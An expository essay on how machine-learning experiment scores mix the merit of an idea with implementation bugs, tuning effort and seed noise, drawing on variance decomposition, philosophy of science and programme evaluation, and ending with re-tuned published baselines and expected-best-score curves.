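# Separating the quality of a research idea from the quality of its implementation and tuning

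## What a research result mixes together

Machine-learning researchers judge a proposed method mainly by experiment. They write a program that implements the method, use it to train a model, and compare the model's score with that of an established method. The score directly measures only that program, run once or a few times with the settings its author chose, but researchers treat it as evidence about the method. This is often reasonable, but a bug can make a good method score badly, and a poor method can score well after a month of adjusting its settings.

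This problem is old, but it matters more now because researchers have begun to train AI models on experimental scores. They hope to improve the models' research judgment, often called "research taste", which is the ability to choose good problems and experiments before the results are in. If the scores depend more on the code than on the ideas, this training may favour ideas that are easy to program over ideas that are right.

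### From an idea to a score

An idea is a proposed method or change, stated in words, that more than one program could carry out. One example comes from training language models. A language model contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The rule that sets each step is the optimizer. The standard optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to set that weight's step size. In 2024 Keller Jordan and colleagues proposed an alternative called Muon. The idea is to update a whole matrix of weights at once and even out the update so that no single direction dominates.

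Nobody could program from that sentence alone. A specification is the written form of an idea that fixes what any faithful program must do and leaves other choices open. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, a guide to doing research with AI agents, give the core of Muon's in two lines:

M(t) = μ · M(t−1) + G(t)

W(t+1) = W(t) − η · NS(M(t))

G is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and M is a running total of past gradients in which older ones fade at a rate set by μ. Any matrix factors into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of its separate directions. The Newton–Schulz procedure, NS, returns approximately UVᵀ, which has the same directions, all at equal strength. The learning rate η sets the step length, and W stands for the weights. These lines leave much unspecified, including how many rounds of Newton–Schulz to run and what to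 do with weights that do not form a matrix.

An implementation is a concrete program that carries out a specification, and the executor is the person or AI agent who writes and runs it. Fidelity is how closely the program matches the specification. A program that accidentally skipped the Newton–Schulz step would run without errors but have very low fidelity.

Choices that the specification leaves open can matter about as much as the idea under test. The public code that Zimmer and colleagues started from implemented Muon without weight decay, a routine technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Their AI agent added it, and perplexity (a transformed version of the loss, where lower is better) improved by about 2%. The agent's new idea, normalising M before the Newton–Schulz step, improved perplexity by about 3%. The two equations don't settle whether Muon with weight decay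 is a better implementation of the old idea or a new idea. The specification determines where the idea ends and the implementation begins, so if the specification is vague, any verdict on "the idea" is vague too.

The finished program still needs settings, and tuning is the search for good ones. Researchers measure tuning by the number of trials or the compute they spend. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that a fair AdamW baseline should tune, including the learning rate, the batch size and the numerical precision. Trying every combination of just three values for each would take 19,683 training runs. In practice, people try a small fraction of the combinations and stop when the budget runs out.

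A result also depends on the particular training run. A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of a run, typically the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing it repeats the run with the same code but different randomness. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its comparisons between training recipes had treated the variation between seeds as zero. Repeating a recipe with only the seed changed produced variation roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote, which covers only the uncertainty from using a limited number of test questions.

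A result also depends on when it is measured. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that two optimizers can switch rank late in training, as the learning rate falls, so a comparison made halfway through can give the wrong ranking.

### Four causes of the same bad score

Suppose a team tests a new optimizer, and it reaches a final loss of 3.30, compared with 3.28 for AdamW. Four different histories could have produced that result. The figures in the table are invented.

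| Cause | What happened | Score the team sees | Score after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak idea | The rule is correctly coded and well tuned, and it does not help | 3.30 | No remedy |
| Bug | The code normalises the matrix along the wrong axis | 3.30 | 3.22 with the bug fixed |
| Too little tuning | The team copied its learning rate from AdamW | 3.30 | 3.22 with a learning rate of its own |
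| Chance | The seed was an unlucky one | 3.30 | 3.26 on average over many seeds |

The team sees only the third column, which is identical in all four rows. Telling the causes apart requires reading the code, tuning for longer, and repeating the run. A weak idea is the only cause with no direct test. The team can only infer it by ruling out the other three, and it can never fully rule out poor tuning because there is always another setting to try.

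An implementation bug can make a good idea look bad. Zimmer and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of memory while testing a method and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". The agent later found that its code was building a large matrix it did not need. Once this was fixed, the method clearly beat the baseline. The team now gives its agents a standing rule to treat a crash as a bug, not as a sign of a bad idea. Silent bugs are harder to notice than crashes because the code still returns a plausible number.

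Wen and colleagues found that the Lion optimizer works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1. A researcher who gives both the same value to control the comparison leaves at least one of them poorly tuned.

Chance also affects results. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write twelve programs for one idea, and a model-based review judged all twelve faithful to it. The programs' accuracies ranged from 86.25% to 87.50%, a difference of two items on a 160-item test set, and a standard statistical test could not distinguish the best program from the worst. A researcher with only one of the twelve could not know where in that range it fell.

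According to *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents handle this ambiguity poorly. An agent whose results have stalled tends to settle on one explanation. It then either keeps tuning a design that cannot work or drops the whole direction along with everything it has learned. Ma and colleagues also include a cause that is not in the table, a test too insensitive to detect a real improvement. Their system, SAGE, writes down three to five competing explanations for a failure and has a second model score them before the agent changes anything. It produced usable measurements on 11 of 12 research topics, against 5 for an agent that reflected once. That is a large gain in getting experiments to finish, but it is weak evidence that the diagnoses were correct, because SAGE sends runs that yield no measurement to a separate repair step, which may account for much of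 the difference.

### When tuning flatters a weak idea

Tuning can also make a weak idea look good. Papers proposing new optimizers have commonly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen and colleagues took an AdamW recipe that many of those papers had used as their baseline, changed only its learning rate, and trained a small model up to twice as fast. A carefully tuned optimizer that was no better than AdamW could therefore have appeared to double the speed when compared with the original recipe. Muon is still faster than well-tuned AdamW, but by less than claimed, and its advantage shrinks as models grow.

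Tuning also lets luck inflate a result. A researcher might test a change that has no effect by running it twenty times with slightly different settings, none of which matters, and comparing the best result with a single run of the baseline. If the noise is normally distributed, the useless change will come out ahead by about 1.9 standard deviations on average, even though the researcher hasn't cheated. Fresh runs of the winning configuration would expose the problem.

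Real research results combine the effects of the idea and its tuning. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) let AI models search for better ways to train a small model on mathematics problems. The starting code reached 48.0% accuracy, and the best result was 69.4%. That result came from simplifying the learning rule, followed by what the team calls precise tuning of the settings. We cannot tell from the 21-point gain how much the simplification would have improved accuracy alone, or how much the original rule would have improved with the same tuning.

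### Outcome reward

Si and colleagues also used scores of this kind to train a model. The scores served as an outcome reward, which is a training signal computed from the measured result of an experiment. One model, the ideator, proposes ideas in words. A second model, the executor, drafts ten versions of the code for each idea, and the system runs the first one that fits into the existing program. Training then adjusts the ideator's weights so that ideas like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The executor does not change, and the ideator receives only the score, with no explanation of why an idea scored as it did.

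Because failed runs score zero in this scheme, an idea's average reward depends partly on how often the executor gets it to run. On the mathematics task the reward is the accuracy itself, so a harmless idea that changes nothing earns about 0.48 every time. An idea that would reach 0.60 when properly coded must run at least 80% of the time to match that. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded its own ideas for this task, 84% of them ran; when GPT-5 coded the same ideas, 42% did. At 84%, the better idea would earn 0.50 on average, more than the idea that changes nothing. At 42%, it would earn 0.25, and training would push the ideator away from it. Si and colleagues note that promising ideas beyond the executor's ability add noise to the reward.

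"The quality of an idea" can mean at least two things. Executor-relative quality is the average result of an idea over the implementations that a given executor would produce, which is close to Ning and colleagues' definition. Best-case quality is the result the idea would give with an error-free implementation and full tuning. A laboratory that wants results this month from its current agents should probably care about executor-relative quality. However, a model trained on executor-relative quality learns the executor's weaknesses along with whatever it learns about research, and what it learned about those weaknesses stops applying when a better executor becomes available.

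Whether outcome reward can train research judgment therefore depends on whether a reward computed from the score can credit the idea separately from the executor, the tuning and luck. It also depends on whether better experimental design can remove this confound or only reduce it.

### Why the question has become practical

Until recently, few people could afford to run thousands of experiments just to train a model's judgment. AI agents have lowered the cost. The longest unattended session that Zimmer and colleagues report lasted more than twenty hours. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People there still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour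 range needed at least one human intervention. In *Scientist World*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) turned 1,000 published papers into runnable research problems, often at reduced scale. Frontier AI systems beat the human authors' method on these problems 74% of the time. The researchers then trained a small model to propose ideas, rewarding it only on real experimental results and using one fixed frontier model to carry out the ideas.

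AI agents have been worse at research judgment than at execution, though this may soon change. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents debugged code and managed their own hardware without help, but they could not tell which feedback deserved a response and struggled to find a new approach after their first hypotheses failed. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its models matched or outperformed skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that research taste remained a human advantage "for now". By October, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had found that one model scored higher than their human experts at designing experiments on fixed problems in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of experimental judgment.

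AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks two skills on the way to automated AI research, coding and research taste. AI Futures Project expects better taste to be the main driver if AI systems ever improve their own software in a self-accelerating loop. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate of improvement in taste they had measured into that model, the probability of such a loop running on taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that the parts of taste they did not measure, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast.

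## What an outcome can show about an idea: the theory

Statisticians deal with a mixed result by writing it as a sum. For one program, run once, the measured gain over the baseline is

Y = q + m + r

The idea mean q is the average gain over all the programs a given executor might write for the idea. The implementation effect m is how far this program lies above or below that average. The seed effect r is how far this run lies above or below the program's average. Both effects average zero by construction, and their standard deviations, σm and σr, measure how much programs and runs typically differ. Ning and colleagues use this model in their audit of AI-written programs.

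One result gives a single number for three unknowns. Running more seeds reduces only the uncertainty from r. After a hundred seeds, the team knows the sum q + m precisely but still can't split it. If q were 0.3 higher and m were 0.3 lower, every score from that program would be the same. Many machine-learning papers test one program per method with a few seeds, so their error bars leave out m.

Splitting the sum takes several programs for the same idea. With J programs per idea and K seeds per program, the variance of the idea's average score is

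σm²/J + σr²/(J·K)

Extra programs shrink both terms, while extra seeds shrink only the second.

### What repetition can fix

In an invented example, suppose idea A has a true effect of +1.0 point and idea B has a true effect of +0.5. Scores vary across programs for the same idea with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and across runs of the same program with a standard deviation of 0.3. A team tests each idea once and keeps the one that scores higher.

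Each score has a variance of 1.0² + 0.3² = 1.09, so the difference between the two scores has a variance of 2.18 and a standard deviation of about 1.48. The difference averages 0.5 in A's favour, so B wins when it falls more than 0.5/1.48, or about 0.34, standard deviations below that average. If the effects follow a normal distribution, this happens 37% of the time. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

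| Programs per idea | Seeds per program | Runs per idea | How often the wrong idea wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 36% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 22% |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 5% |

Running one program with five seeds barely reduces the error, and unlimited seeds would still leave it at 36%. Spending the same five runs on five programs reduces it much more. With fixed resources, even a second seed per program is worthwhile only if writing a program takes more than about 22 times the resources of running it. Bringing the error down to 5% still requires 24 programs per idea, because the gap between the ideas is only half the spread among programs. A longer list of candidates makes errors more likely. Ning and colleagues point out that an idea near the bottom of the list can win if its programs vary widely, even when the best idea is well ahead of the second best.

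The winning score also overstates the value of the idea behind it. When the team tests each idea once, the winning score averages 1.37, but the idea behind it is worth only 0.82 on average. About nine-tenths of the excess is implementation effect, which a team keeps if it reuses the winning program but should expect to lose if it reimplements the idea from scratch, perhaps for a larger model. Ning and colleagues therefore treat reusing a program and promoting its idea as separate decisions, and they ask for fresh implementations before anyone promotes the idea.

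### Errors that depend on the idea

So far, we have assumed that programs for A and B go wrong equally often. Now suppose A is hard to program, and the executor makes a mistake that eliminates the gain in 60% of attempts at A but only 5% of attempts at B. The average gain is then 0.40 × 1.0 = 0.40 for A and 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 for B.

More repetition now makes the team more confident in B. B wins about 56% of the time with five programs per idea, about 72% with a hundred, and about 96% with a thousand. Repetition removes random error, but it can't remove error that depends on the idea, because that error is part of the average the results converge to.

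Tuning can produce the same bias even when every program is correct. Suppose A gives its gain at only one setting in twenty and B at one in four, and the team tries ten random settings for each. The search for A misses every good setting with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, while the search for B does so with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The comparison is heavily biased against A despite the equal tuning budgets. Averaging over a hundred such searches would not reduce the bias, but trying more settings in each search would. With sixty settings, the search for A would miss every good setting only about 5% of the time.

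The choice of test can also favour one idea. In Ning and colleagues' model, the gap between two ideas can differ between the selection data and the final evaluation data. If the gap changes sign, extra programs make the wrong choice more certain.

The team must also decide how to score a failed run. Ning and colleagues score an outright failure as a 10% relative loss of accuracy. If the team in the example counted each failure as a loss of half a point, A's average would drop to 0.10 and B's to 0.45. If it left failures out of the average, A would lead by 1.0 to 0.5. The team can leave out runs that crash, but it can't do the same for runs with a silent bug, because it can't tell them from fair tests of a weak idea.

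### Two definitions of quality

Whether the team is wrong to choose B depends on which quality it wants to measure. In symbols, executor-relative quality is

Qₑ(idea) = the expected value of Y over executor e's programs and over seeds

This is the idea mean q from the first equation, with the executor named. Its value depends on the executor's skill, instructions and budget, and on the score the team gives to failures.

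Best-case quality replaces the average with a maximum:

Q*(idea) = the highest expected value of Y, over seeds, that any faithful program reaches at any settings

The two definitions rank A and B differently. For this executor, Qₑ is 0.40 for A and 0.475 for B. The example doesn't determine Q* exactly, because some working programs will beat their idea's average by making better choices about details the specification leaves open. But if the results of working programs are spread equally widely around 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, A's best case is half a point higher.

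The ranking by Qₑ can also change even if the ideas stay the same. A would rank ahead of B if an executor got A working in more than 47.5% of attempts and did no better with B.

A team can estimate Qₑ by averaging the scores of a random sample of the executor's programs. This average is an unbiased estimate of Qₑ, so it is a sound reward if Qₑ is what the team wants. However, averaging more scores does not make it an estimate of Q*.

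If one faithful program gives a gain of 0.8 and keeps giving it on fresh seeds, then Q*, the idea's best case, is at least 0.8, provided the team has tuned the baseline equally well. Bad results make a high Q* less likely but never rule it out. Even after twenty programs give no gain, the twenty-first might be the first correct one.

Using the best score from several programs to estimate Q* introduces a different bias. If the scores of an idea's programs have mean q and standard deviation s, the best of five averages q + 1.16s. For two ideas with the same mean but standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.3, the best-of-five scores average 1.16 and 0.35 above that mean. Some of this excess may be real, because a program that makes good choices shows what the idea can do. The rest is luck with seeds and test questions. A reward based on the highest score includes both, so it would push an ideator towards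 ideas with erratic results.

### Several ideas, several executors

To see how much of a result is due to the executor, the idea mean itself has to come apart:

q = g + a + b − d

The general worth g is the idea's fully tuned gain, averaged over executors. The executor effect a is the executor's overall strength, which raises or lowers every idea's gain equally and so cancels when the team compares ideas. The interaction b is how much better or worse the executor does with this idea than the executor's overall strength suggests. The tuning shortfall d is the gain the team misses by stopping tuning early. Neither b nor d cancels, and either can reverse a ranking of ideas.

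Educational researchers developed generalizability theory to deal with the same problem in ratings. *Modeling unit non-response and validity of online teaching evaluation in higher education* gives the example of students rating lecturers. If every student rates every lecturer, the design is crossed, and a harsh student lowers every lecturer's marks equally. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* deals with teachers who each rate only their own school. In that nested design, a low rating may mean a poor school or harsh teachers.

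Machine-learning research mostly uses the nested design, since the people who propose a method usually implement it too. A good result may then reflect a good idea or a good programmer. In a crossed design, every executor implements every idea from the same written specification, writing several programs for each idea. The team can then make the comparisons below.

| What the team compares | What it learns |
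|---|---|
| Runs of one program with different seeds | Seed variance |
| Programs by one executor for one idea | Implementation variance, once it subtracts the seeds' share |
| The gap between two ideas under different executors | Interaction between idea and executor |
| The same idea with small and large tuning budgets | At least part of the tuning shortfall |
| The gap between two ideas, averaged over executors | Difference in general worth |

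The repeats are necessary because, with only one program for each pair of idea and executor, the team can't tell an interaction from an unlucky program. A second seed matters less, because an unlucky seed and an unlucky program harm a ranking equally.

The first worked example shows why it helps to use different executors. Suppose that 0.3 of the implementation variance of 1.0 is really interaction between idea and executor, which one executor cannot reduce by writing more programs. With five programs from one executor, the idea with the lower general worth then wins 30% of the time, compared with 22% if there were no interaction. Even with unlimited programs from that executor, the error would be 26%. With five executors writing one program each, it is again 22%.

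This works only if the executors have different weaknesses. A crossed design can show that an idea's result depends on who carries it out, but it can't distinguish a weak idea from a good one that every executor gets wrong. AI agents built on similar models, for example, may all misread a specification in the same way.

### Duhem's bundle

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone, because a prediction follows from the hypothesis only together with assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the failure does not show which. A test of a new training method likewise depends on assumptions about the code, the settings, the seed and the sensitivity of the benchmark.

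Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault's experiment showed the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Duhem as saying that the result condemned the whole system that Newton and his followers had accepted. He thought that physicists who cared enough could have kept the idea that light consists of particles and changed something else in the system.

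Researchers often can't tell which assumption to give up when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they again proposed an unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. But Vulcan didn't exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit. A researcher deciding whether to debug a method or abandon it faces much the same problem, and past success with one choice is a poor guide to the next case.

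The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. He held that a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough other beliefs. The two theses are often combined as the "Duhem–Quine thesis", but Gillies, in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, calls the joint name something of a misnomer because they differ in important respects. Duhem's version is enough for machine learning, because researchers can usually defend an idea against a bad score by saying that the learning rate was wrong, without revising logic.

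The philosophers Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend both suggested that whether a research programme succeeds depends largely on the talent, resolve and resources of the people behind it, an idea close to the executor effect. If they are right, a method backed by a large laboratory will tend to look better than an equally good method without one.

The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that people exaggerate the problem, because an excuse can be logically possible without being reasonable, and scientists can use more than deductive logic to judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says this answers Quine too quickly, since he held that the rules of good reasoning are themselves open to revision. Still, Laudan's point seems right for a team judging research ideas, and the team can apply it using probability theory.

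A failed first attempt is stronger evidence against an idea that is easy to implement than against one that is hard. Suppose a team gives an idea a 50% chance of being good, and that a good idea always shows a clear gain if the code works, while a worthless one never does. The first attempt then shows no gain. If the idea is easy, and the executor fails with ideas of this kind 5% of the time, Bayes's rule lowers the chance that it is good to about 5%. If the idea is hard, and the executor fails 60% of the time, the chance falls only to 37.5%.

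Further attempts help if their errors are independent. At a failure rate of 60%, five null results lower the chance that the idea works to about 7%. If all five programs misread the specification in the same way, they count as little more than one attempt. Checking the code may take less work than repeating the attempt. A review that cut the chance of an undetected failure to 5% would make a single null result as informative for the hard idea as for the easy one. Duhem left scientists to decide what to blame using their "good sense". Known failure rates can replace some of that judgment if the team can measure them.

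### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that judging whether an experiment was done well can be harder than it looks. Experimenting is a skill, and he holds that the only direct sign of having used it properly is getting the right result. When scientists disagree about what the right result is, they have no agreed way to tell a competent experiment from a bad one. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress* (Franklin, 1999) describes it as a circle in which a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus gives, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome.

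Collins's main case is the early search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that a large aluminium bar at the University of Maryland was picking up about seven signals a day, far more than most theories of the universe allowed. Six other experiments found nothing. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a summary of Collins's account, notes that Weber criticised all six, and that some of Weber's critics found fault with five of them. The scientists Collins interviewed judged each other's work partly by reputation, laboratory size and even nationality. Collins concluded that they had no scientific criteria that could settle the question. As Feiten observes, this doesn't follow, since people may use poor criteria when better ones exist.

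Collins contrasts this dispute with attempts to build a new type of laser. The laser was difficult to copy, but he remarks that nobody ever doubted whether a given one was working (quoted in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Experiment in Physics*). Reproducing a published training method is like building the laser, because the executor has a known score to aim for. Testing a new idea is more like building a gravitational-wave detector, because nobody knows what score a correct program should give.

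The regress can also affect when people stop looking for mistakes. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, a magnetic property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), they stopped searching for systematic errors when they got a value of 1, as their theory predicted. Many later measurements led physicists to agree on a different value. An executor that debugs a program only until it beats the baseline makes the same mistake. It checks disappointing results more closely than pleasing ones, and it gives more attention to ideas it already believes in.

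The usual reply to Collins is that physicists can check an apparatus without knowing the answer they are looking for. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors, which registered them. Weber's method of analysis could not detect such pulses. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and they analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method without finding a signal. Weber admitted a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his two detectors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that physicists rejected his claim by reasoned judgment, although they followed no formal rule.

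Collins answers that he never called the critics irrational or replication impossible. He makes the narrower point that a test pulse is useful for calibration only if it resembles the unknown signal closely enough, and a determined opponent can dispute the resemblance. One researcher objected that a pulse at one end of a bar differs from a wave that acts on the whole bar, and he tried to calibrate his own detector with a small rotating bar instead. Defenders of calibration reply that this case is unusual, because in most physics experiments the substitute signal is clearly good enough.

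A machine-learning team can calibrate an executor in a similar way. The team gives the executor specifications for twenty methods whose gains it already knows, mixed with some changes it knows are useless. If the executor's programs show the expected gain for only eight of the twenty methods, the team can use 60% as its estimate of the failure rate in Bayes's rule. The useless changes show how often the set-up produces a false gain.

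Collins's objection has some force here because an AI executor has probably seen code for well-known methods during training. It may program them correctly and still fail on a new idea of equal difficulty, in which case calibration would make it look more reliable than it is. Methods published after its training data ended are a better test, but they still have to resemble the new ideas in complexity, and the team has to judge for itself whether they do.

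Physicists have other checks, and the philosopher Ian Hacking stressed intervention, in which an experimenter changes the object in a known way and looks for the expected effect. A biologist who stains a cell and sees the colour change under the microscope has some reason to trust the image. Hacking also pointed to agreement between instruments that work on different principles, since they are unlikely to produce the same false pattern. Similarly, a result about a training method is easier to trust when separately written programs agree on it, ideally programs written in different software and by different executors.

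Statistical thresholds must also rise with the number of attempts. Particle physicists used to accept a new particle when the data rose three standard deviations above the background. A deviation that large, in either direction, happens by chance in 0.27% of cases. They moved to four standard deviations, or 0.0064%, once they realised how many graphs the field plotted every year. An AI system that tests thousands of ideas has the same problem. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a thousand useless changes would produce two or three deviations that large, and about half of them would look like improvements.

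### Theory failure and implementation failure

People who evaluate social programmes face the same confusion in a more practical form. A school or clinic adopts a programme, nothing improves, and officials must decide whether to drop the programme or deliver it better. The sociologist Edward Suchman proposed a way to tell in a 1969 essay, reprinted in Russell Sage Foundation's *Readings in Evaluation Research*. He divided the path from programme to result into two steps:

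programme → causal process → desired effect

If a programme doesn't change the causal process, Suchman calls this program failure, now better known as implementation failure. If the process changes but the desired effect doesn't follow, the theory has failed. In his example of an obesity clinic, patients who attend may not lose weight, or losing weight may not prevent heart disease. An evaluator who measures only heart disease can't tell which step failed.

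Carol Weiss, another early evaluation researcher, later drew a related distinction. An implementation theory lists what staff are supposed to do and what should happen along the way, while a programmatic theory states the mechanism that is supposed to cause the change. She found that many evaluations had only an implementation theory, so they could show whether staff did the work but little about why it should have helped.

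Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, describe a case that shows why the middle step matters. A county in Florida set up a programme to coordinate care for patients leaving state mental hospitals, and researchers compared it with a similar county that had no such programme. Only 36.3% of the programme's patients had contact with a community service within a month of leaving hospital, against 81.3% of patients in the other county. More of the programme's patients also returned to hospital, 46.9% against 38.5%. The programme hadn't delivered prompt care, so its apparent harm is very little evidence about whether prompt, coordinated care works.

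Evaluators call the mistake in such cases a type III error, often crediting the term to Dobson and Cook. The 2022 study *We start where we are* defines it as blaming a null result on the programme when poor delivery was the cause. (Type I and type II errors are false alarms and missed effects.) To avoid this mistake, evaluators can measure fidelity. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) recommends checking whether staff delivered the prescribed content to the right people, as often and for as long as the design required. Such checks often find large gaps; one treatment programme for adolescents delivered only about half the prescribed hours.

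Carroll and colleagues also report that people carry out simple, specific programmes more faithfully than complex or vague ones. In one study, family doctors were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones. Here, in a field far from machine learning, implementation error depends on the idea. Carroll and colleagues add that the essential parts of a programme may be the hardest to deliver, and so the most likely to fail.

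Suchman's middle step applies well to machine learning when an idea comes with a mechanism. Muon is supposed to even out each update so that no direction dominates. A team can measure the strengths of the separate directions after the Newton–Schulz step. If they are far from equal, the program doesn't implement the idea, and its final loss is no evidence against Muon. If they are nearly equal and the model still doesn't improve, the result is stronger evidence against the theory. The team can make this check early in a run and without knowing what final score to expect, so it avoids Collins's circle. The check doesn't test tuning, because a faithful program with a bad learning rate would still pass.

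Many proposals have no measurable mechanism. A suggestion to "mix in more varied data" might work for several reasons, and its author may not have a particular one in mind. The team can then check only whether the code follows the wording of the specification, which leaves little to check if the specification is vague.

Separating the two failures doesn't always rule out a fault in the theory. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that a programme's inability to move the causal process is itself a reason to question the thinking behind the programme. The same is true of a training method that careful programmers repeatedly fail to get working. Its specification may leave out something essential, or the method may be too fragile to be useful. Those failures count fully against the method's executor-relative quality but only weakly against its best-case quality.

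A team also cannot simply discard the unfaithful programs and average the rest. Ning and colleagues warn that such a filter depends on which programs the executor happened to write, and that it can change which ideas remain in the comparison. If only three of twenty programs for a difficult idea pass the check, those three may have taken the easiest reading of the specification, and their average would then reflect only that reading.

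## Published comparisons re-run with equal tuning and matched code

A paper that proposes a method usually reports that the method beats an established one. Its authors normally run both methods, and they know their own far better than the baseline. Since 2017, several teams have repeated such comparisons under more even conditions. Some tuned every method equally hard, while others moved every method into a shared codebase so that one team implemented them all.

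### Old baselines, tuned again

In 2017 the standard network for modelling text was the LSTM, a 1990s design that reads one word at a time. Two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS (found by an automated search), had better published results on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) re-tuned all three with a program that used the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for the next. It adjusted at least six settings per model, and one search took about 1,500 trials. The table gives perplexities for models of 24 to 28 million weights.

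| Model | Best earlier result | After re-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Runs that differed only in seed varied by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable. They think the highway network gained least because its inventors had already tuned it extensively, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a method. The tuning program also set some design choices, such as how to divide weights between the word table and the rest of the network, so the LSTM's gain does not come from training settings alone.

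Settings that suit one dataset can also work poorly on another. On a second collection of text, an LSTM with the settings found for Penn Treebank scored 76.3, and re-tuning lowered this to 65.9. That change is larger than any difference between the three re-tuned designs. Re-runs can also put a method at a disadvantage. On a third dataset, Melis and colleagues trained for about a tenth as long as the highway network's inventors had and did not match their best result.

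In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven variants of generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They tried 100 random settings for each variant on each of four image datasets, then repeated the best setting 50 times with new seeds. They concluded that most variants reach similar scores with enough tuning, so published improvements may come more from larger computing budgets than from better algorithms.

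Their own results suggest a weaker conclusion, that the ideas did make a difference but their ranking depended on the dataset. On photographs of faces, the variants' best scores ranged from 30.0 to 65.6 (lower is better), far more than the variation between seeds. The variant that did best on faces did worst of the seven on handwritten digits. In 2020, Kevin Musgrave and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion about metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Using the same network and tuning procedure for every method, they found that years of reported progress had been marginal at best.

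Equal effort still leaves open which settings to search. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, showed that this choice can decide the ranking. Their main example is Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies. Leaving out a small correction, Adam moves each weight by

step = α · m / (√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, and v is a running average of its square. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and most people leave it at 0.00000001. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is nearly constant and the step becomes roughly (α/ε) · m, which is the update used by an older optimizer called momentum. Adam can therefore approximate momentum, but only if the tuning search includes large values of ε.

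An influential 2017 comparison tuned only the learning rate and its decay, and found Adam worse than simpler optimizers on every task. Choi and colleagues tuned all the settings, with tens to hundreds of trials per task, and Adam did at least as well as momentum on all seven of their tasks.

This result implies that a method that can imitate another has a best-case quality at least as high as the other's, whatever experiments show. Adding settings to a method never lowers its best-case quality, but it may make the good settings very hard to find. A useful comparison therefore needs a stated limit on how much searching is allowed.

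### The best score as a function of budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting a curve instead of a single best score. The curve gives the score a researcher should expect from the best of n trials, for every n up to the number actually run. If each trial picks its settings at random, and V is the score of one trial, then

E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

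The sum runs over all possible scores v, and P(V ≤ v)ⁿ is the chance that all n trials score v or less. Subtracting the chance that they all score less than v gives the chance that the best score is exactly v. A team can estimate these probabilities from the trials it has already run, so plotting the curve requires no new experiments.

Suppose method A scores 80 with half of its settings and 78 with the rest. Method B scores 85 with one setting in ten and 70 with the others. If n settings are drawn independently at random, B's expected best score is 70 · 0.9ⁿ + 85 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

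| Trials per method | Expected best, A | Expected best, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.5 |
| 5 | 79.9 | 76.1 |
| 10 | 80.0 | 79.8 |
| 20 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| 50 | 80.0 | 84.9 |

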